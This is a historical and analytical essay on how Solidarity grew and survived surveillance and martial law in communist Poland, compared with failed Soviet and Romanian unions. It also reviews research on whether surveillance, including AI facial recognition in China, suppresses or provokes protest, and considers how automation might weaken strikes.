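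The strikers' early demands reflected the defeats of 1970 and 1976. Przystanek Historia's *Sierpień 80 w Gdańsku* lists a monument to the dead of 1970, jobs for people sacked after June 1976, and a written guarantee of the strike committee's safety, signed by the provincial party secretary.

The strike nearly ended after two days. The director accepted the shipyard workers' demands, and Lech Wałęsa, a sacked electrician who had become the strike's leader, declared it over. Workers at smaller plants had joined by then, and they feared the police would crush them once the shipyard went back to work. Walentynowicz and three other women ran to the gates to stop people from leaving. Only a few hundred stayed, but that night the strikers formed a single committee for the plants, with Wałęsa as its head.

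A joint committee made it harder for the government to buy off one factory at a time. Deputy Prime Minister Mieczysław Jagielski tried anyway, talking to each workplace separately until 22 August, when he signed a receipt for the committee's demands, in effect recognising it.

The strikers made 21 demands. Borusewicz put the political ones first, starting with the right to form independent unions, and most of the others concerned pay, pensions, food supplies and working conditions. Two activists painted the demands on wooden boards and hung them at the gate, because the state media were pretending the strike was only about money. Seven intellectuals, including the historian Bronisław Geremek and the Catholic editor Tadeusz Mazowiecki, came to advise the committee. The workers distrusted them at first but needed people who could negotiate the wording of an agreement with the government.

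On 30 August the interior ministry counted more than 700,000 strikers at over 750 plants. The government signed the Gdańsk Agreement the next day. In September the new regional unions merged into one national union, Solidarity, instead of a looser federation. The European Solidarity Centre says the union reached ten million members out of 12 million wage earners, while a later American intelligence estimate was "more than nine million".

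### What the police knew in August 1980

The police already knew the main organisers. Walentynowicz, Wałęsa and Borusewicz belonged to the Free Trade Unions of the Coast, a small group that had worked openly since 1978. During the strike the interior ministry ran an operation called "Summer-80" to watch the plants and reduce the opposition's influence on the workers. Its count of the strikers suggests that it was well informed.

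The government had no way to use this information. According to the Polish state history institute, IPN (2006), the leadership considered martial law in August 1980 but dropped the idea as impossible to carry out.

Better monitoring could have helped the police most before 14 August, when the strike plan depended on a handful of people. If officers had read their messages and detained them the night before, the shipyard might have worked normally that day. But strikes had been breaking out around the country since July, so another plant might have taken its place. Once hundreds of thousands of people had stopped work, the police could do little immediately with a list of their names.

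### Lists and tanks in December 1981

The names became useful 16 months later. The ministry drew up its first list of people to intern on 28 October 1980, less than two months after the Gdańsk Agreement. Officials were considering about 1,200 people at that stage, according to Niemcy dla Solidarności's *Code name Jodła*. Polak and Galij-Skarbińska, in *Internment Camps During Martial Law*, describe further lists in December and throughout 1981.

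The government also watched public opinion. Between September and late November 1981, support for Solidarity fell from 74 to 58 percent in surveys, while confidence in the government rose from 30 to 51 percent. IPN thinks these results considerably influenced the decision to act. The ministry had helped produce these results by provoking tension and by secretly recording a meeting of Solidarity's leaders in Radom, then publicising what they said.

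On the night of 12–13 December the authorities cut all telephone lines, including those of ambulances and fire brigades. The historian Tomasz Kozłowski writes on the website Polish History that the operation involved 80,000 soldiers and more than 60,000 militiamen and secret police. They detained over 3,000 people that night and eventually interned 9,736. That was about one in every thousand members of Solidarity, which suggests that a state may need to remove only a small fraction of a mass organisation's members to stop it from coordinating.

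Lists also helped the police end strikes at individual plants. Militia units broke through the gates at night behind tanks, drove the workers outside, lined them up and picked out those on their lists. At the Wujek coal mine, a special unit opened fire and killed nine miners. The last sit-in, by 1,200 miners underground at the Piast mine, ended on 28 December.

The government then punished strikers much more severely. It put important plants under military discipline, so missing work became a serious offence. By August 1982 it had fired more than 55,000 people. The helicopter factory in Świdnik sacked 178 workers for a 15-minute strike.

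The government also seized the union's money, and in 1985 it gave $4.8 million of it to the official unions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Solidarity Funds Shifted* (1985). Activists in Wrocław had saved almost all the money in their regional account, 80 million zlotys, by withdrawing it a few days before martial law. *Skarb Solidarnosci* (Welyczko, 2010) describes sacks of banknotes that barely fitted into a small Fiat. The activists left the money with the local archbishop, Henryk Gulbinowicz, according to the city's website, wroclaw.pl.

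AI would have made much of this easier. A state could now produce an internment list in hours, update it every day and include the people most likely to replace each leader. It could freeze a union's account before anyone reached the bank. Cameras would also make it harder for well-known leaders to hide, and Solidarity's underground depended on a few who had escaped. But AI would mainly have replaced clerks. The government needed about 14 soldiers and police for every person it interned, and many of the soldiers were conscripts who disliked the job. One recalled being too ashamed to look at people in the street.

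### Seven years underground

In April 1982 Zbigniew Bujak, Władysław Frasyniuk and other leaders in hiding formed a national commission, known as the TKK. They wanted it to coordinate the regions rather than command them, which was sensible because any member might be arrested. In October parliament formally banned Solidarity. The TKK called for strikes and demonstrations on 10 November, but the response was so weak that IPN calls the failure the authorities' greatest success against the underground.

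The CIA's secret memo *The Opposition Movement in Poland* (1986) describes what remained four years later. The TKK had five to seven members and a staff of 70 to 100. Below it were about 24 regional commissions and hundreds of factory committees, but their leadership was fading and few people wanted to risk arrest by taking over. In Silesia, the factory committees paid little attention to the regional commission. Activists suspected that the police had infiltrated some groups, and rivals accused one another of working for Moscow.

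Some estimates suggested that up to six million people still paid Solidarity dues. The CIA thought this figure was inflated, partly because underground papers that had once been free now had to charge readers. Sympathy was much wider than active membership. Even the government admitted that 5.5 million people had not voted in the 1985 election, which Solidarity had asked them to boycott, though some presumably stayed at home for other reasons.

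Solidarity had survived as an independent organisation but had lost most of its power as a union. Workers still held brief strikes over local grievances, and the authorities punished those who started them. Wałęsa had given up on national strikes as unrealistic. The underground succeeded mainly in publishing and teaching, and the CIA expected more of the underground's future leaders to be doctors and professors than shop-floor organisers.

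That forecast soon looked too pessimistic. In the spring and summer of 1988, strikes spread through mines, ports, steelworks and shipyards, and the government agreed to talks that led to the union's legalisation in April 1989. Chenoweth (2013), in *AFL-CIO Support for Solidarity*, is only partly right to see the strikes as proof of the union's strength. Many of the strikers were too young to have taken part in 1980, and the underground leadership had not planned most of the stoppages. But the strikers demanded the return of Solidarity by name. Seven years of leaflets, lectures and broadcasts had probably done more to preserve that demand than to preserve the factory committees. The legal union of 1989 attracted only about two million members, a fifth of its former membership.

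### How far the Church and foreign money carried it

The CIA considered the Church's support crucial. Parishes took up educational and welfare work straight after martial law was imposed, while Solidarity was in disarray. Activists lectured workers on collective bargaining in church halls. But the bishops were cautious allies, and the government hoped they would help calm the country.

The American trade union federation, the AFL-CIO, gave about $4 million in all. Its early shipments went mostly through one office abroad, which the Polish and Soviet security services watched closely. Police seized a convoy of three trucks at the Swedish border and filled a Warsaw football stadium with the contents to show on television. The AFL-CIO then opened several other routes. Foreign unions also persuaded the International Labour Organization to investigate Poland, and the AFL-CIO lobbied Washington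 to keep sanctions until Solidarity was legal again.

Chenoweth believes that this campaign was essential to the union's survival. He worked closely with the AFL-CIO at the time and admits that he is not impartial, but the money did go a long way in Poland. Divided among 10,000 activists over seven years, the AFL-CIO's $4 million and the CIA's $20 million would have given each about $340 a year, roughly an average Polish annual wage at black-market exchange rates. Most of the aid actually paid for equipment and help for prisoners' families, but it was enough to make a considerable difference to an underground of that size.

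Foreign money could not make anyone strike, however. It was already arriving in 1982, when the November strike failed, and in 1986, when the CIA found factory organising in decline. The workers who struck in 1988 were angry about prices and wages, and Mikhail Gorbachev's government in Moscow was less likely to intervene.

### The Soviet union of sacked workers

Vladimir Klebanov was a mining engineer from the Donbas who had complained about safety violations since 1958. The authorities sacked him and confined him in a psychiatric hospital for about five years. In the 1970s he went to Moscow to ask for his job back. He met other people with similar complaints in the waiting rooms of the party, the prosecutors and the official unions. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *KLEBANOV, Volodymyr Oleksandrovych* describes how they began writing joint letters, which nobody answered.

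In November 1977 Klebanov and his fellow workers held a press conference for foreign journalists. A delegation of 20 to 30 then visited the KGB to explain that they did not oppose the Soviet system, and officers promised to deal with their problems if they stopped talking to the press. Police put Klebanov in a psychiatric hospital again that December. After his release he announced a free trade union, assured people that joining was legal, and attracted about 200 members. Police detained him on 7 February 1978. The union collapsed after they also arrested his two closest helpers.

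A union's main power is its ability to stop production, which Klebanov's group mostly lacked because most of its active members had already lost their jobs. They came from different cities and workplaces and had met in queues. They also avoided the dissidents, who had more experience of arrests and better contacts abroad, because they hoped that keeping their distance would protect them.

A second group, SMOT, started later in 1978 with autonomous local branches, which made it harder to destroy by arresting a few leaders. *A Chronicle of Current Events* reported that the police arrested one founder, Vladimir Skvirsky, on a charge of stealing library books. Yet SMOT's bulletin, issued in four copies, appeared until 1992, according to the University of Toronto Libraries' *Informatsionnyi Biulleten' SMOT*. SMOT outlasted Klebanov's union, but more as a samizdat circle than as a body that could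 call a strike.

### Romania's union on the radio

In early 1979 a Romanian doctor, Ionel Cană, and Gheorghe Calciu, the priest who had preached against official atheism, planned a free union called SLOMR. Savoaia, whose thesis draws on secret police files, found that officers were listening as the two men discussed whether to use their real names. Radio Free Europe announced the union on 4 March, and police arrested Cană, Calciu and the economist Gheorghe Brașoveanu six days later.

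The founding declaration listed 20 names, most of them supposedly workers from the town of Turnu Severin. Investigators could not match those names to real people, and the bugged conversations suggest that the founders invented them to make the union look stronger. Cană insists that he met these workers.

People responded to the broadcast. Some complained about unfair dismissals, but others mainly wanted help to leave the country. Cană later claimed about 2,400 members, while the figures in the police files range from 157 to 200. Two sympathisers in Timișoara gathered about 20 signatures before police arrested one of them in April. Radio Free Europe then stopped reading out the names and addresses of new members. This may have protected them from the police, but it also stopped them from finding one another, and the union was finished by the summer.

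Although the radio could make SLOMR famous in a day, it could not give the union a base in a factory. Calciu's church also did not protect him the way the Polish Church protected many of its priests.

### Why only one of them grew

| | Soviet free union | SLOMR | Solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size early on | About 200 members | 157 to 2,400, disputed | Over 700,000 strikers |
| Earlier networks | Waiting rooms | A few dissidents and radio listeners | Workmates, strike veterans, open opposition groups |
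| Protecting institution | None | None at home | Catholic Church |
| First response | Psychiatric confinement, arrests | Arrests within a week | Negotiation |

Solidarity grew much larger than the unions that failed, but its founders had once been just as weak. The Free Trade Unions of the Coast probably had a few dozen activists in 1978. Polish police harassed them, had them sacked and often detained them for 48 hours, but mostly left them free to go on organising. If the police had treated them as the Soviet police treated Klebanov, the shipyard strike might have had no planners. Because the police held back, the organisers had two years to find one another, and by August 1980 arresting them would have risked spreading the strike.

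Numbers were not enough either. In August 1977 tens of thousands of miners in Romania's Jiu Valley went on strike, and the country's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had to come and promise concessions in person. When they went back to work, the authorities sacked or moved many of the organisers and sent large numbers of police into the valley. The miners had no joint committee with other industries and no lasting union to enforce the promises. The Gdańsk strikers nearly made the same mistake on 16 August 1980.

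Poland had all the advantages at once, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. Surveillance explains less of the contrast with the other two countries, since the police knew the leaders in all three.

### Hong Kong, Belarus and China Labour Bulletin

Governments have recently closed independent unions without much technology. The Hong Kong Confederation of Trade Unions had about 145,000 members when it voted to disband in October 2021. One of its best-known leaders, Lee Cheuk-yan, was in prison over unauthorised protests, and its former chair, Carol Ng, was awaiting trial under the national security law Beijing had imposed in 2020. Confederation officials said members had received threats. The city's teachers' union had announced that August that it would disband, after Chinese state media called it a "malignant tumour" and the government cut ties with it. Both unions were legal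 organisations with public leaders, so the authorities had little need for AI to find them.

In Belarus, workers at several large state firms went on strike in August 2020 over a rigged presidential election. Managers sacked strikers, police jailed organisers, and the strikes faded. In April 2022 the security service, still called the KGB, detained leaders of the Belarusian Congress of Democratic Trade Unions, which had condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Supreme Court dissolved the federation in July, and a court later sentenced its chairman, Aliaksandr Yarashuk, to four years in prison. Belarus had facial recognition, which may have helped police identify people at street protests, but ordinary raids and trials are enough to explain the end of a federation with about 10,000 members and a registered office.

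Han Dongfang, who helped to organise an independent union in Beijing during the 1989 protests, later founded China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group that supported workers in mainland China. The group closed in June 2025, blaming debts and a shortage of money. Hong Kong's political climate had probably made it harder to raise money, but there is no public evidence that AI monitoring caused the closure.

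AI could play a larger role than these cases suggest, because they all involve organisations that already existed. Monitoring may matter more when a few workers are planning their first strike. Censorship could also keep workers at different plants from coordinating. China Labour Bulletin mapped strikes largely from social media posts, and software that deletes such posts quickly can leave workers in one city unaware that others have stopped work.

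### Would automation end the strike?

Solidarity had power because the government needed its members' labour. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need. A ruler who could replace strikers with AI workers might be able to ignore a strike. The paper is referring to AI that outperforms top human experts and to robots that can replace manual workers, which were far beyond the systems of April 2025. It cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate and could eventually cost less than $1.

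Partial automation could weaken strikes much sooner. Suppose a plant earns the state $1 million a day and the strikers' demands would cost $20 million. If production stops completely, the state loses as much in 20 days as it would by giving in. If machines keep 80 percent of production going, losing that much takes 100 days, and many strikers would run out of money before then.

The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* compares an automated economy with states that live on oil or minerals. Such states need few workers and can use their revenue to pay the police and buy off the public. But Iran is a good counterexample. In late 1978 its oil workers went on strike and cut production by more than half, which helped to bring down the shah. They were a small part of the workforce, but the government depended on them.

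An automated economy may depend in the same way on the people who maintain power lines, ports and data centres. The *Review* points out that robotics lags behind the AI that does desk work, so miners and electricians may keep their bargaining power longer than accountants. Sacked accountants could still march or refuse to cooperate, but like Klebanov's members, they would have no production to stop. The *Review* also suggests consumer boycotts, but these seem weaker under a party-state, which can own the only supplier or live on exports.

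A strike stops production and also shows people how many others are willing to defy the government. The 700,000 Polish strikers did both. People without jobs can still show this by gathering in a large enough crowd. But it would take far more people to frighten a government that did not need their work, and automated police would make it harder still.

If essential work falls to a few thousand technicians, each will have more power than a Gdańsk welder had. But a government could pay a few thousand people very well and watch them all closely, which it could never have done with Solidarity's ten million members.

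## Whether more surveillance produced less resistance

Secret police forces watched people partly to prevent protests, but closer surveillance may not have led to fewer protests. Surveillance can reduce protest by frightening people or destroying the trust they need to organise. It can also increase protest by making people angry.

The effect of surveillance on resistance is hard to measure because police go where they expect trouble. If a steel town has both more officers and more strikes than its neighbours, the officers may have provoked the strikes, or the government may have sent the officers because the workers were already restless. The best studies look for differences in surveillance that had nothing to do with how rebellious people were.

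### Secret police and strikes in Upper Silesia

The political scientists Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski used formerly secret personnel records to count the secret police officers in every municipality of Upper Silesia, an industrial region of southern Poland, from 1945 to 1989. They also searched Solidarity's archives and found 276 protests in the region between 1980 and 1986, fewer than one per municipality on average.

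Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest, where a standard deviation measures how much municipalities typically differed from the average. When Hager and Krakowski compared each municipality only with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences such as location and religion, the figure rose to 0.16. They also randomly reassigned the officers to municipalities 10,000 times, and the results suggested that chance alone would rarely produce a link as strong as the observed one.

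Quieter resistance, by contrast, was lower where surveillance was heavier. The government expected people to do "voluntary" unpaid work on some Saturdays, and many signed the attendance list and then did nothing. Officials recorded the value of the work, so Hager and Krakowski treated a low value per resident as a sign of sabotage. Each additional officer was associated with 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage.

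None of this rules out that the government sent officers to restless towns. Hager and Krakowski therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much surveillance a place gets but has no other connection with protest. Their variable was whether the secret police had recruited a local priest in the regime's early years. The Church had assigned most priests before the recruitment campaign began, usually to fill a vacancy, so it was arguably chance whether a parish had a priest the police could win over. Recruited priests helped find more informers, and their municipalities ended up with more officers.

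Suppose municipalities with a recruited priest had two more officers than the others and 0.2 standard deviations more protest. If the priests affected protest only by bringing in officers, each extra officer would account for 0.1 standard deviations more protest. This calculation uses only the differences in policing that the priests produced, so it isn't distorted by the police also sending officers to restless towns. With the actual data, Hager and Krakowski again found more protest and less sabotage where there were more officers.

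They also checked whether the places where the police recruited priests differed from other places. Neither earlier unrest, the number of officers before 1949 nor the make-up of the population in the Prussian census of 1871 predicted where the police succeeded. But a census from 1871 can't show where newcomers settled after 1945, which matters because Nalepa and Pop-Eleches found that Polish priests were easier to recruit in resettled areas.

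Recruited priests might also have influenced protest directly through their sermons, which would violate the method's main assumption. But these priests seem to have made churchgoers less hostile to the regime, so any such influence should make Hager and Krakowski's estimate too low.

A more serious limitation is that many of the strikes probably took place before martial law, when Solidarity was legal and had millions of members. The study is weaker evidence on whether surveillance provokes resistance when no such union exists.

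### Anger and the wish to prove one is no informer

To explain the result, Hager and Krakowski interviewed 20 people and collected 62 dissidents' testimonies. In their computer analysis of the testimonies, anger was the emotion most closely linked to surveillance. One dissident, Michał Luty, was about to leave home when he heard the doorbell and saw his neighbour letting in two security officers he recognised. He was angry, and more so because he could do nothing about it.

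They also argue that surveillance gave people a reason to show which side they were on. Anyone might be an informer, so newcomers had to prove they were not. When Kazimierz Świtoń joined an opposition circle at a church in Katowice in 1977, the others suspected him and asked him to join a public hunger strike. He agreed, and they accepted him. At the Katowice steelworks, colleagues distrusted a new union leader, who responded by publicly demanding that the managers resign. Informers could also pass such tests, as Wolfgang Schnur did for years in East Germany.

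Both explanations seem plausible, but dissidents' testimonies are a biased source because people who stayed home out of fear rarely left any. Some testimonies do mention fear. One activist stopped working for the union after his first encounters with the secret police, and another recalled that many people were too afraid to read the underground press. People who resisted may have felt mainly anger, while everyone else felt mainly fear.

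The explanation for the fall in sabotage is weaker. Hager and Krakowski argue that Solidarity told its members to behave well so that the government would have no excuse to attack them. But their data on Saturday work cover 1975 to 1979, before Solidarity existed. They also cite a 1988 survey in which trade union members reported less sabotage than non-members. Solidarity was still illegal then, so most of these members probably belonged to the official unions.

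Ordinary fear could explain the fall in sabotage more simply. Hager and Krakowski doubt this because sabotage also fell where officers had no instructions to look for it, but residents were unlikely to have known about those instructions. Because a worker who shirked on a Saturday acted alone and a striker acted with hundreds of others, more officers could have frightened people out of shirking while angering them into striking.

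### What informers did to trust in East Germany

Lichter and colleagues studied the long-run effects of informers on East German society. They used the fact that the central government made nearly all political decisions, but each district's Stasi office decided how densely to recruit informers. Two neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could therefore have the same laws but quite different numbers of informers.

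East Germany's district borders were fairly arbitrary, because the government drew them in 1952 with conflicting aims and some last-minute changes. The districts disappeared after reunification in 1990. Lichter and colleagues compared counties along these borders. To exclude differences in informer density that came from a county's own rebelliousness, they predicted each county's density from the average in the rest of its district.

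They then used surveys of people's lives after reunification. A county with about a third more informers than average had these differences:

- Trust in strangers was 0.1 standard deviations lower.
- People earned €84 a month less, or about €1,000 a year.
- They spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed.

People in such counties were also less likely to be self-employed, intend to vote or take an interest in politics. Trust fell before the economic losses occurred, which fits the view that people who distrust others invest less in education and start fewer businesses.

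The effects were larger where a border divided counties that had belonged to the same province before the Nazi period, so old cultural differences probably don't explain them. But we can't tell from the surveys how much trust people had lost by 1989. Many East Germans discovered who had informed on them only when the Stasi files opened in the 1990s, and some of the mistrust may date from then.

### How surveillance can cause both anger and mistrust

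The Polish and East German results are compatible. More surveillance can anger people, which makes more of them want to act, while also reducing the trust that helps them organise.

Suppose a factory has 200 workers who are angry enough to strike if someone they trust asks them. Organisers can reach 80 percent of them, so 160 strike. More surveillance raises the number of angry workers to 300 but makes people so suspicious that organisers can reach only half, so the number of strikers falls to 150. If a well-known union can instead call the strike publicly, workers don't need a private invitation, and the same increase in surveillance raises the number of strikers from 200 to 300.

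Poland had a public union, Solidarity, in 1980 and 1981. Hager and Krakowski think that without it, the anger might have led to only a few spontaneous protests, as in the 1970s. East Germany had no such union, and it used informers to make private invitations to protest dangerous.

Lichter and colleagues measured trust in strangers, but the people who marched in Leipzig in 1989 relied mainly on their friends. A society can lose much of its trust in strangers and still have many small groups of friends who would demonstrate together. Losing that trust probably does more harm to a new union or party, which needs strangers to cooperate for years.

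East Germany also had far more secret police per head than Poland. Hager and Krakowski estimated what happened when a Polish town got one more officer, which doesn't show that Poland would have had still more protests with a force as large as the Stasi.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The evidence on digital surveillance mostly suggests that it reduces protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman faced the same problem as Hager and Krakowski, because Chinese police buy more facial recognition after unrest. They therefore used the weather, since thunder or heavy rain can change how many people protest on a given day for reasons unrelated to policing. They predicted unrest from 18 kinds of weather data, then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

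More surveillance did produce less resistance. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of weather that favors protest by about a quarter, so weather that would normally have led to four extra incidents led to about three. When the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. Police forces that bought the technology also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of those recruits were desk officers. This is some of the best evidence so far that AI can replace police officers as well as help them.

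Cities' AI purchases, unlike the weather, did not vary by chance, so cities that bought more AI may have differed in other ways that the researchers could not measure. The main estimate is also imprecise, narrowly missing the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance in two of its four versions. The unrest data come from news reports of 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020, including demands and threats as well as protests. Police who got better at stopping protests may also have got better at keeping them out of the news. The data also end before the blank-paper protests of 2022.

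Surveillance might reduce unrest by helping the police arrest organisers, or by helping the government learn what people want and provide it. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) tested these explanations using the Golden Shield, a Chinese police project that linked population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. If someone on a blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, for example, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip.

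Counties got the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in those that already had it with changes in those that did not. Security spending rose by 4 to 12 percent more in counties that completed the first phase early, while their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. In the roughly 660 counties that tested the cameras, the number of recorded political prisoners almost doubled relative to other counties.

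Xu argues that a government that doesn't know who its serious opponents are has to keep everyone reasonably content. Once it can identify them, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. The results fit this theory, but some of the extra security spending may have paid for running the new system. The rise in prisoners was also small in absolute terms, at about 0.1 per county each year, or around 60 a year across all the test counties. By 2017 the difference had disappeared, perhaps because the police had already arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or because the rest had learned to hide.

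More arrests do not necessarily mean fewer protests, so Xu's study supports the facial recognition results only indirectly. A newer study by the sociologist Han Zhang measures protest itself. According to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), Zhang's team analysed 51,611 government contracts and found fewer protests in Chinese cities that digitally monitored their own grid workers. These workers must carry phones that track their movements and must upload live photos to prove they are on patrol. The summary does not give the size of the effect, but the finding suggests that AI can also improve human surveillance by keeping grid workers from shirking.

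Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied the effect of new surveillance using two Chinese pilot projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. People became more compliant at first, but the effect faded as they got used to the surveillance and reassessed the risk of breaking the rules. Even stronger surveillance could not sustain the initial rise. The study measured everyday compliance, though, and someone who starts ignoring minor rules again may still be afraid to join a protest.

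*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, attributes the inconsistent findings in this field to treating all digital surveillance as one thing. Visible cameras work by making people restrain themselves, while software that identifies people lets the police intervene. This distinction would explain why cameras without facial recognition did so little to reduce unrest, and why compliance might fade while arrests continue to work.

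### Informers and software in the same experiment

The Polish and Chinese studies differ in country, period and political system as well as technology, so comparing them can't show whether people react differently to informers and software. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu 2023) tested this directly. In March 2019, 539 students at two Chinese universities filled in paper questionnaires about an imaginary dispute in which their university had moved students from a new dormitory to a bad one without refunding the difference in rent, and some of those students were planning to complain online to the Ministry of Education.

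Some of the students then read that the university was using informers, others that it was monitoring students digitally, and the rest that it did not know who was taking part. The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading this:

| Change compared with no surveillance | Informers | Digital monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in fellow students (0–10) | −1.4 | −0.6 |
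| Approval of the university (0–10) | −1.4 | No clear change |
| Share of students expected to join | −17.9 percentage points | −15.8 percentage points |
| Own willingness to join (1–4) | No clear change | −0.28 |

Digital monitoring damaged trust less than half as much as informers did, and it did not clearly turn students against the university. But it discouraged protest at least as much as informers did. Students seem to have become less willing to join mainly because they expected fewer others to join, not because they trusted one another less.

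The experiment probably exaggerates the difference in trust. Its description of informers mentioned betrayal and trading information for personal gain, which would make most people indignant, while the digital version had nothing similar. The protest was also an online complaint, so digital monitoring was the more obvious threat. A dispute over dormitories is also very different from joining a banned union. Still, only this study compares the two kinds of surveillance under the same conditions, and its results suggest that a government could replace informers with software, keep much of the deterrence and provoke less resentment.

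### Does anger require people to notice?

In Upper Silesia, people could be angry about surveillance because they often caught the police at it. One interviewee said the secret police tried to hide their surveillance but did it badly. In 1989, students at a polytechnic spotted an agent secretly taking pictures at a conference. They escorted him to the door, and one gave him a card with the names and photographs of everyone in their student association. A similar confrontation seems unlikely with software that reads messages on a distant server.

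Hager and Krakowski therefore expect digital surveillance to provoke less resistance, though they call this speculative. They also suggest that people can escape it by staying offline, but escape is much harder in a city full of cameras.

People seem to mind surveillance most when it is aimed at them personally. In the summer of 2023, 4,507 people in mainland China took part in an online experiment about a fictional character. Negative feelings such as anger and helplessness rose clearly only when the government monitored the character's own devices. Cameras that watched everyone did not clearly increase these feelings, though they did make people feel less happy and secure. In separate interviews, some people said they barely noticed street cameras, and one saw no difference between being watched by a camera and by other people in the street.

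Quiet AI monitoring would therefore probably avoid much of the backlash that clumsy officers caused in Poland. But it would also frighten fewer people. The students in Xu's experiment expected a smaller protest because they had just read about the monitoring. If nobody knows about a system, it can prevent protests only by helping the police intervene.

Acting on surveillance can also reveal it. If the police detain 20 organisers a year in one city, and each has 50 friends and workmates, up to 1,000 people a year have reason to wonder how the police knew. A government can make its surveillance less obvious by acting early with small measures, such as a cancelled ticket or a dismissal on some pretext. The person affected may suspect the police, but few others will notice, and many will put it down to bad luck.

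The Chinese studies found less visible unrest, but they can't show that anger is absent. People in China may be as angry as Polish workers were, but they have no independent union like Solidarity to turn that anger into strikes. If the lack of such a union explains the difference, quiet monitoring matters less than preventing one from forming.

Quiet monitoring may also damage friendships less than informers did, since nobody has to wonder which friend is reporting to the police. But it can still weaken people's belief that others will turn up. A church or union that meets in person can partly restore that belief, because people who see 200 others in the room every week know they are not the only ones still willing to come.

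## Why the communist regimes fell

In the autumn of 1989, East Germans quickly learned how many others were willing to protest. On 4 September about 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was East Germany's ruling party). Nine weeks later more than 300,000 marched through the city, and within three days the Berlin Wall was open.

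Years of peace prayers contributed to the fall of the East German state, but the Soviet Union had also stopped protecting its allies, East Germany was running out of money, and many communists across the bloc had lost interest in their own system. If the regimes would have fallen anyway, the survival of churches, unions and samizdat is weaker evidence about whether AI surveillance could make a regime permanent.

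### How a protest of ten can stop at one

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) tries to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, 16 months before the shah of Iran fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who replaced him, privately doubted that the shah would fall. As late as December 1978, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

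Kuran's explanation starts from preference falsification, in which people hide their real views, so even a government's opponents don't see how weak it is. People who dislike the government weigh the discomfort of hiding their views against the penalties for speaking out, which shrink as more people speak out.

Suppose ten people each have a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before they will join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 9. The first person protests alone, then the second joins, then the third, and so on until all ten are protesting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would still protest, but nobody else would join a protest of one. A group can therefore produce one protester instead of ten even though its members' opinions are almost the same.

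Surveillance can stop this process in two ways. The police can arrest the first mover, the person with threshold 0, so that nobody starts. They can also frighten people. If that raises everyone's threshold by one, nobody starts either, and the police don't have to know who the first mover would have been.

Arrests are less effective at preventing a protest when several people are willing to start it. If three people in a group of ten would protest even if nobody else did, and the other seven would join once one, two, and so on up to seven others were protesting, the police could arrest two of the three and still face a protest of eight. Independent institutions helped to provide such people and a regular place where others could see them.

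The example also suggests that even excellent monitoring might not let police predict an uprising. Police who knew everyone's threshold to within one person could not tell whether to expect one protester or ten. But they could still arrest the people likely to protest first without predicting the outcome.

Kuran's theory is hard to test because nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so it can explain almost any revolution afterwards. Kuran also warns that it is easy to make a revolution look inevitable once it has exposed people's hidden grievances. The same caution applies to explanations of 1989 that rely on debt or diplomacy.

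### Thirteen Mondays in Leipzig

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann, who wrote the review *Why did the East Germans rebel?*, counts demonstrations in Leipzig on 13 consecutive Mondays from 25 September to 18 December. Her peak figure and those of two German museums show how fast the crowds grew:

| Monday in 1989 | Approximate turnout in Leipzig |
|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 |
| 2 October | Up to 20,000 |
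| 9 October | 70,000 |
| 6 November | More than 300,000 |

Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied five waves of Monday demonstrations, 42 in all, between 1989 and 1991. She argues that the marches made public what many people had privately learned about how bad the regime was. In Kuran's account, people mainly learn that it has become safer to say what they think, but Lohmann argues that they also learn about the government. They learn most from a march when more people come than they expected, and when the newcomers are moderates, because everyone expects the dissidents to be there. The marches slowly died out once people had little left to learn from them.

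Both theories fit the turnout figures. Marching also became much less dangerous after 9 October, which could by itself explain much of the later growth. The earlier rise from 20,000 to 70,000 is more striking because the government was still threatening to shoot.

Expectations alone can greatly change the chance of a successful revolt. In her review, Lohmann gives an example in which ten people would all gain from a new regime, but three of them must revolt to bring it about, and each has a different private cost of joining. If they all expect the others to stay at home, nobody has a reason to join. But with the same people and the same grievances, there is another stable outcome in which each person joins with a probability of about 28 percent, and the revolt succeeds about 57 percent of the time. Surveillance can therefore help to prevent protest by making people expect others to stay at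 home, as Xu's experiment with Chinese students also suggested.

### The evening the police withdrew

On 2 October the police used batons and dogs against the marchers, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 2, 1989*, published by a museum in the city's former Stasi headquarters. The party wanted to end the protests for good the following Monday and openly threatened to use firearms. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989* reports that 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting that evening. According to the BBC's *East Germany 1989*, many protesters feared a repeat of the massacre in Beijing four months earlier, which Egon Krenz, a senior member of East Germany's Politburo, had praised.

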